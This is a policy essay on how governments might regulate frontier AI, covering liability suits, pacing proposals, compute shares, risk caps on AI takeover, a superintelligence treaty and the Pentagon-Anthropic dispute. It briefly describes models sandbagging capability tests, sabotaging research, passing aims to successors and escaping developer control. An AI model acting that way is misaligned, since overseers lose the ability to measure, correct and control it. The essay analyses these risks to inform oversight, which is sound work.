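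Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Bonta himself called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If such incidents are common, OpenAI may look less careless by comparison, but any developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one.

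The case concerns a model in testing, so it could extend liability to the period before release. It could also change a company's conduct after a minor incident, before a disaster occurs. Still, the state sued four months after the attack, and a judge may take much longer to order anything. The parties also disagree about basic facts. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but OpenAI's technical report says its staff made the connection and informed Hugging Face.

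Lawsuits like this can make developers more careful about limited harms, but not about catastrophes too large for any court to make them pay for.

### Tightening the rules as evidence comes

When Amodei argued in June for tightening rules as evidence comes in, he also asked governments to prepare to respond faster to new dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he warned that when a company fixes a detailed list of requirements in advance, the least important ones can take up 95% of the compliance work while the list misses some of the biggest risks. It is much harder for a legislature to revise a law than for a company to revise such a list.

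Amodei accepts that targeted rules may stop being enough, perhaps "relatively soon". Powerful AI could then be more like weapons-usable nuclear material than like an aircraft. He gives the example of severe biological risk, where attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. Amodei is one of the best-known advocates of tightening rules gradually, but within three months, by September, he had moved beyond testing and wanted developers to slow down.

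The weakness of Amodei's June position is timing. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of it would take effect too late to address the dangerous swarm of agents that he had come to fear by September. Rules that respond to evidence need to take effect faster. Congress could write stricter duties now and let an agency activate them when a model reaches a stated level of capability or a developer loses control of a model.

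### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock (2026) make a bolder version of the reply in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They argue that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form its risks will take, and that governments need years to hire experts and learn how to handle secret information. They think even a 5% chance that a measure would help justifies its cost to taxpayers, provided that it does little to hold back innovation.

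They recommend mandatory reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, public testing centres, better security and much higher pay for technical staff. Independent audits would follow once the reporting system worked. The reporting burden can be small. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

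Winter and Bullock also worry that early rules will become obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of which models a law covers, and they favour rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

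They oppose outright bans on three grounds. Research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, AI might help prevent other catastrophes such as pandemics, and a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They also anticipate four objections to their own plan:

- Officials with new powers may use them too eagerly. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures provide information rather than control, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.
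- Flexible agencies answer less directly to voters. An unprepared government, they reply, is more likely to end up improvising a drastic and undemocratic emergency project.
- A government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. They take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, and suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.
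- Private bodies could do the regulating. Even then, they argue, a competent public office would have to license and supervise those bodies.

Leaving out emergency powers protects against abuse but makes the plan weaker against a fast-moving danger, because a government could know exactly what was happening inside a developer and have no legal means of stopping it. Winter and Bullock accept that real regulation may become necessary once dangerous systems are imminent. They wrote in April, before the summer's incidents, and readers who think such systems are now imminent can accept most of their reasoning and still want restrictions now.

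### Measurement and the size of the risk

Any stronger regime would also need the people and tools that targeted measures put in place. An official can't enforce a limit on capability growth without a way to measure capabilities, or stop a secret training run without inspectors who can recognise one. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's first search shows why, since an intrusion from January stayed undiscovered until August. The need for these people and tools is a good reason to begin with audits and reporting, but it doesn't show that they will be enough.

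Experts also disagree about how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and the summer's incidents don't show how likely it is.

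Scher and colleagues respond that even a 10% risk would be unacceptable in any other industry. This is a persuasive reason to act, but the choice of policy depends on how much each measure would lower the risk. A halt that reduced it from 10% to 2% would be very valuable, while one that only moved the work to a less careful country might leave it at 10% or raise it.

### An agreement not to build superintelligence

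People who accept that targeted measures are not enough disagree about what else to do. Those who think safety research mainly needs time tend to favour limits on the speed of AI development. Others trust neither companies nor foreign rivals and want a single state-led project. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could build superintelligence safely in the foreseeable future, so they propose an international agreement not to build it.

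The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. A halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the coalition would try to bring in nearly every state.

| Activity | Rule | How the coalition would check |
|---|---|---|
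| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban | Inspection of data centres and monitoring of chips |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval in advance | Monitoring of each run, including whether it uses only approved methods |
| Smaller training runs | No restriction | No monitoring of the run |
| Holding more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities | Supply records, electricity use, inspections and intelligence |
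| Research towards more capable general AI | Ban | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Use of existing models | Allowed | Checks that chips are running models and not training new ones |

The agreement's upper training limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as much compute as this limit. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect many universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier developers.

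The research ban is the most unusual term. Scher and colleagues dislike it but consider it necessary, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor. But ideas are easier to hide than data centres, so this part of the agreement would be the hardest to verify.

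The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or openly broke the terms, then "other means" to disrupt their work. The wording could cover sabotage or military force, so enforcement might start a war. The restrictions would last until researchers had been reliably solving alignment problems for years and governments had controls against misuse, which could take decades.

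Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse for liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If it is distant, the agreement would create intrusive powers long before the danger they are meant to address.

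The agreement would also leave existing chips in place, which preserves today's uses of AI but would let a country that withdrew resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues designed it for a world in which AI could not yet automate much AI research. They warn that once it can, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control how people use existing models, which would require more invasive monitoring. AI now does a growing share of the work of developing new AI systems, so this warning already applies to part of their plan.

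They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing has the political will for such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. They also see a downside to waiting, because each year there are more chips in more places and researchers find cheaper ways to train dangerous models.

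## Legal limits on the speed of development

A speed limit is milder than the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. Private companies would keep building and selling AI, and the law would limit how fast the frontier could advance. Supporters usually call this pacing.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, AI company employees asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or describe any rules. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, people then argued over when pacing would be prudent and whether it made sense even to prepare for it.

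The AI Futures Project followed a week later with four proposals for American rules. It had worked on them for less than a week and calls them tentative. In its more ambitious scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries agree on a common pace before any regulates heavily at home. The group now thinks domestic rules may be a better place to start. It would begin with a pause, move to either compute shares or an age limit on the models that do AI research, and finish with a cap on risk.

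### A temporary pause

The simplest rule would stop companies from improving their best models, including those they use only internally, until officials had a better rule ready. A regulator could enforce the pause by requiring each company to use its compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave the rest idle. Companies could still earn money but could not train a new frontier model.

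Auditors would check how the company was using its chips. The AI Futures Project sees two weaknesses. A company could generate training data and save it for later, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. Both would help it move faster once the pause ended.

New chips would also keep arriving during a pause. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, so a one-year pause would end with four times as much compute, and lifting the pause suddenly might start a faster race than the one it stopped. The Project worries about this mainly for long international agreements, for which Plan A includes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction".

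### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second proposal, each developer would use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that its outside customers were real. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice. A developer could still use the customer share for research, for example by having another company use its model to produce training data and then buying that data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both.

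The safety share is harder to police, because most research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its research than any inspector. The Project proposes requiring companies to publish this work. A developer that used the share for capability research would then pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. But developers may respond by keeping their newest code out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models.

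The Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%. Companies would publish all results and nearly all code, but could withhold code that reveals a model's design if they got approval in advance. Researchers could ask the auditors for more secrecy case by case. The government would raise the share to 25% only once the rule was producing safety research without much progress in capabilities.

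The Project assumes that published safety work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective research share is 10%. In Gan's model, a share of 25% lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 22 months and a share of 7.7% lengthens it to 30, so a share of 10% would give a takeoff of between 22 and 30 months. The two groups built their models separately and a regulator shouldn't expect such precision, but the comparison suggests that even this strict rule would add less than a year.

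Because compute is only a rough guide to progress, the Project would also have auditors measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the shares. Auditors could combine private tests with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks. A company might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research to avoid stricter shares. The Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on such tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for evidence of it.

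A fixed share also adds most of the extra time early, when models are weaker. The Project would rather have that time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI is better at helping with safety research.

### Only older models for AI research

The third proposal comes closer to that aim. It would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out or assist AI research. This would barely constrain research when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as the newest one, but it would constrain research much more when AI is rapidly improving AI and the gap is large. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

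The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor. The public would probably have access to new models before developers used them for AI research, which is the reverse of current practice.

Auditors would need to know how old a model was and what it was doing. The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to recognise AI research from records of a model's activity. It wants to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could then describe capability research as safety research. One solution is to allow safety research only within a published share of compute, as in the second proposal.

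Commenters on the AI Futures Project post raised two further problems. Developers often keep modifying a model, so it is hard to say when training ended. Capabilities could also build up during the nine months without real-world evidence of whether the models behave as intended. Customers' use of the new models would provide some of that evidence, but it would not show how a model behaves when it runs a developer's research.

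### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit the risk of AI takeover directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as a company's employees, would estimate the probability that the company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit.

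A company could meet the limit in whatever way reduced the risk most. It might use an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, or stop using a model it had caught trying to influence its successor. It could also move quickly when it had good evidence that doing so was safe. The other three proposals don't reward these choices.

The Project gives an example with three developers. It starts from the same full-speed case as Gan's baseline, an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk. The cap is meant to bring the total down to 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The monthly limit for each developer follows in two steps:

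1. **Convert the total risk into a hazard.** Probabilities don't add up from month to month, but hazards do. A 40% risk is a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40), or 0.51.
2. **Divide it.** Three developers over 18 months make 54 developer-months, and 0.51 / 54 is about 0.95% a month. The Project rounds this to 1%.

The same calculation for a 75% risk gives about 2.6% a month, so each developer would have to reduce its monthly hazard by almost two-thirds.

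However, 18 months is the length of takeoff without the rule. If the cap slowed developers down, they would be exposed to the danger for longer. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the limit that keeps the total at 40% would be about 0.57% a month. The table shows what happens if a regulator keeps the first limit while circumstances change.

| Developers | Length of takeoff | Monthly limit for each | Total risk |
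|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 0.95% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 months | 0.57% | 40% |
| 3 | 30 months | 0.95% | 57% |
| 4 | 18 months | 0.95% | 49% |

A fixed monthly limit for each company therefore doesn't cap the industry's total. To do that, the regulator would have to set a budget for the whole industry and lower each company's allowance when takeoff lengthened or another developer joined. Existing developers would then have a reason to oppose new ones.

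These figures assume the hazard is the same every month and for every developer. The Project expects less risk early in takeoff and more later, so the limit would start lower and rise. The calculation also adds the developers' risks together as if they were independent. If all three depend on the same untested safety method, they will probably succeed or fail together, and the total risk will be lower than the sum. The calculation leaves out foreign developers and misuse by criminals. The 40% and 75% figures are both illustrative.

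Even the stricter limit is very lax by the standards of other industries. The Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk averages about 14,000 times that per hour, and the possible outcome is far worse than a plane crash.

The hardest part is knowing whether the assessors are right. A developer with a true risk of 1% a month would get through 18 months without disaster about 83% of the time, and one with twice the risk about 70% of the time, so a clean record would do little to show which assessor to believe. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's data centre, leaves the government time to act. But it is harder to agree on than a late sign, such as a billion deaths.

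Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and the Project concedes that it is hard to build an institution that resists this pressure. Assessors might also overlook dangers outside the company, such as a rival stealing the model. A company could meet the monthly limit and still neglect the long-term research it would need to control later systems.

### Using the rules against one company

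A government could misuse a risk cap more easily than a compute rule. The AI Futures Project points out that a 70% customer share applies to every frontier developer alike, so officials can't raise it for a company they dislike. Officials could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but the compute records would still be evidence of it. A risk estimate is a judgement, so a company that suspected bias couldn't prove it.

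Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.5%. With equal weights, the average is 0.93%, which is under a 0.95% limit. If officials double the weight of the most pessimistic assessor, the average rises to 1.08% and the company has to stop. The Project would use the same weights for every company, which prevents the most obvious favouritism, but officials who knew which assessor distrusted a particular company could still choose weights that hurt it more than its rivals.

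Equal compute shares would still burden some companies more than others. A company with a popular product could easily devote 70% of its compute to customers, while a young company that mainly did research might have to leave most of its chips idle. A 5% share would also give the most research compute to the developer with the most chips. Officials would still decide which companies the rule covered, who counted as an outside customer and what a company could leave unpublished. A compute rule is harder to aim at one company, but legislators can still design it to favour some companies over others.

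### Amodei's two essays and Anthropic's delay

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling powerful AI. He considers current models a rich source of evidence, and believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing, he means that companies continue training but take enough time to make each model safe.

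He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

By November he wanted legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises in more detail:

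- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
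- Companies could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. The capability thresholds are closer to the project's risk cap, since both let a company go faster if it can show that it is safer, and both would depend on judgement in the same way. Amodei did not propose compute shares. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes clear that complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

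Anthropic also took several steps by itself. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, to better protect the weights and improve the models' alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work.

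Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a sacrifice, and better evidence of his sincerity than an essay. But rivals remain free to keep developing during those six weeks, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves little.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect of such waits if the whole industry observed them. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The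 effect is small because researchers continue with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. By this estimate, the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants in law would provide about four months of the year or two he hopes for, and the other principles would have to provide the rest.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost too short to discuss. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks AI can be built safely and has great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safety was impossible. They therefore disagree mostly about whether anyone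 can make such systems safe in the time a slowdown would gain, and the waiting period itself provides no evidence on that.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) argues that the leader of the winning company should not write the rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts its leaders would keep to any plan that got in the way of the business. He also objects that Anthropic wants the government to require practices that Anthropic has already adopted, which gives it an advantage over competitors that have not.

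Karpf's most specific criticism is that embedded evaluators invited by a company lack the protections that let bank supervisors do their job, which are a legal mandate to be there and large fines to back them up. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply for a job at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

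A reader of the AI Futures Project post made the related point that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company can cooperate while the findings are harmless and withdraw when an audit would delay a training run. To prevent this, the law would have to make access mandatory.

Amodei's November principles address part of this, since legislation would make the evaluators compulsory and let testers block training. They don't remove Karpf's concern about authorship. A common limit tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whichever company is ahead. The nine-month rule, for example, would let the leader do its research with a better old model than its rivals have. Preserving the ranking also makes a limit easier to agree on, because every developer can slow down without losing its place. But because a limit tends to favor the leader, there is reason for Congress to set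 the numbers and for people outside the industry to check them.

### Whether domestic limits let China win

An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers, so opponents conclude that it would give up the American lead. One reader told the AI Futures Project that its plan hands China "the keys to the kingdom".

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States can use its lead to slow down temporarily, then speed up again if China is about to overtake it. It thinks there is room for this because it expects China to need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It also hopes that China would introduce its own limits out of concern for safety. Even if China did not do so at first, American officials would gain experience that could help with a later agreement.

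The Project argues that a year would be worth having by citing its estimates of the risk under the plans that accompany Plan A. It believes the difference between Plan C+ and Plan D illustrates how much a country could reduce the risk by using the extra time well. Plan A would gain far more time, because international agreements could last for years or decades. The same forecasters produced the estimates and the proposals, so the estimates help explain the group's reasoning but are not independent evidence for it.

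Amodei's reply resembles the Project's, but he relies more on slowing China. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. He also welcomed the hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents that the White House arranged in September. Each side can use it to warn the other of an accident, but not to check whether the other has slowed down.

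Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the objection more directly. A law professor at Peking University, he coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In his view, it rests on three false promises:

- **A lasting lead.** AI spreads too fast for one. The measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
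- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Abiri gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
- **Greater security.** Without safeguards, both sides face more disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

The third argument is the most relevant here. Winning a race to an uncontrollable system would not make the winner safer, so a lead is valuable only if the leader can use it to be careful. The second argument supports clear safety standards but offers little support for a speed limit, which slows development on purpose. The first argument can even count against a speed limit. If leads disappear within months, racing for a lasting advantage is futile, but the United States also has little time for a slowdown.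 The 9% and 2% figures are differences in scores, which don't translate directly into months of progress.

American officials would have to notice in time that China was catching up, and a Chinese developer could hide its best model. Companies that had moved their compute and staff to other work might need months to return to full speed. A promise to speed up again if China gets close might deter China from racing, or it might convince Chinese leaders that the slowdown isn't serious. Gan's work suggests that slowing the leader late in takeoff can increase the global risk, yet that is when the Project most wants extra time. The case for a purely domestic limit depends heavily on how China would respond, and nobody has evidence of that.

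### Legal authority and the time to make rules

The AI Futures Project believes that the government could make companies slow down now with almost no preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. A comment on its post argues that no existing law allows this. The two most likely candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not let a president impose peacetime tariffs, which makes courts less likely to rule that it lets a president limit AI research. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to increase factory production, so using it to restrict data centres would be a novel reading.

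The commenter expects the whole process to take four to six years. Congress would have to pass a law, then fund and staff an agency. The agency would have to publish a draft rule and answer public comments, which often takes 12 to 24 months, and a judge could then suspend the rule. Even after the Enron scandal, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts.

Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as after the attacks of September 2001, and that the administration already keeps models off the market without a specific law. Informal pressure can work quickly, but it is a poor basis for a speed limit because companies can't plan around it and officials can apply it to one developer and not another. Four to six years looks like an overestimate for a determined Congress, which could write the limits into the law itself and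 skip much of the rule-making. Even a two-year wait might be too long, because in *Analyzing SB 27*, a later AI Futures Project article, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all give median forecasts of 2027 for when AI will match the best human AI researchers.

California may act sooner. On 7 December state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of compute that goes into frontier research and impose a delay before new models can do such research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, though the bill leaves the percentage and the length of the delay blank. From July 2027 a state agency could impose other limits on the rate of progress. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the same package of bills includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

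The state's attorney general is co-sponsoring SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill. He supports it too, but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 could gain about a year, though they consider this quite optimistic. They advised one of the bill's sponsors, but they also found serious gaps in it. The delay would not apply to models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may outperform the older, larger models that the bill allows, and a company could use the smaller model for its research. Startups could also do AI research with a frontier developer's newest model and pass on what they learned.

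Checking compliance would be difficult at first. Developers could choose how to count their operations, and those with more types of chips would have more ways to make their research share look small. Independent verification of the figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit them.

Congress could also override California's rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the federal discussion draft from June, which would bar state rules for three years, could conflict with parts of the California package. A developer that expects Congress to override California's rules has little reason to rearrange its research before April.

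## State control of development, from compelled contracts to a single project

Under a speed limit, companies still choose what to build and whom to serve. A government can gradually take over those decisions through soft nationalisation, often without buying any part of a company.

### From contract terms to ownership

The table lists the main levers, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Lever | What it lets the government decide | What limits it |
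|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and contract terms | What its agencies may do with a model, and which companies earn public money | A company can turn the contract down |
| Export controls and customer approvals | Which buyers, at home or abroad, may have chips or use a model | Customers may switch to foreign or open-weight models |
| Embedded officials | What the state learns about daily work and, if the officials have a veto, what managers may do | Officials need the expertise to understand what they see |
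| Equity stakes | How to vote the state's shares and, with a large stake, who sits on the board | A small stake brings little control |
| Compulsory orders | Which orders a company fills first and, more doubtfully, what work it must accept | The courts and the wording of the Defense Production Act |
| Monopoly of compute | Who can train a frontier model at all | Allied countries make many of the chips |
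| Outright ownership | The goals, staff, pace and users | The purchase price, and whether the staff stay |

The government has already used the second lever on a finished model. In mid-2026 it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because officials believed they knew a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted them, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Anthropic considered the problem limited, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Amazon's part suggests that the few cloud companies that host frontier models can also influence the release of those models.

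Embedded officials can have different powers. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants watch and report. In 2008, by contrast, the government took control of two failing mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and replaced their chief executives, although private investors still held shares. An equity stake without these powers is a weaker form of control. The Trump administration has talked of taking stakes in AI developers and already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

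The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten its control in stages. Washington would first gather information, then attach conditions to training and release, and then draw developers into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. A takeover would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. Four events could speed up this process: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discovered too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

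The stages do not have to come in that order. The Pentagon tried to dictate the terms for its use of a frontier model before Congress had passed any general law on testing such models.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

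The Pentagon did not want a supplier's rules to restrict lawful military operations. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic agreed by that Friday (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

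After the deadline passed without a deal, Hegseth took a different approach and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Trump went further and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because each letter relied on a different law.

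The two threats are hard to reconcile. An order under the Defense Production Act would have implied that the military could not do without Claude, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to direct heavy industry. The last extension before the dispute runs through September 2026, so any order after that date depends on another renewal.

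Some of the Act's powers are much better established than others. President Biden used its information-gathering power to require developers to report their safety tests. Governments also routinely use the Act to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. With Claude, the Pentagon would get the same service as other customers but get it first.

The Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used this allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. Presidents have barely used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

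Rozenshtein thinks the legality of an order to Anthropic would depend on whether the Pentagon was asking for an existing product or a new one. Some agencies have claimed that the Act lets them order things a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, finds that the text doesn't clearly state this. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

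If the Pentagon wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell such a service to anyone, so the order would be for a new product. Neither argument is certain to win, though the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In a roughly similar case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government relied on a weaker law in that case, so it is only a partial guide. Forced retraining might also violate freedom of speech if courts regard a developer's training choices as expression, a question they have not settled.

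The government's legal position is therefore strongest for demands that would give it the least lasting control. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who used to work on the technical side of a frontier developer, expects an existing model to fall behind the frontier within about three months. To stay current, the Pentagon would need a continuing supply of new models, and a reluctant developer could train those models to refuse the disputed tasks. To remove the refusals, the government would again have to compel retraining.

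The compute monopoly Hastings-Woodhouse describes would also take the law beyond its usual use, because it would rely on the rarely used allocation power. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly a way to give government orders priority.

A threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

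### How the dispute stands

The two courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

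On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model would shut down during a military operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, so the courts disagree about the government's motives as well as its powers.

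Much of the argument was about whether the Pentagon's response was proportionate. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from a company it didn't trust, and that Congress requires agencies to consider milder steps like this first. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared that Anthropic would add new restrictions, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

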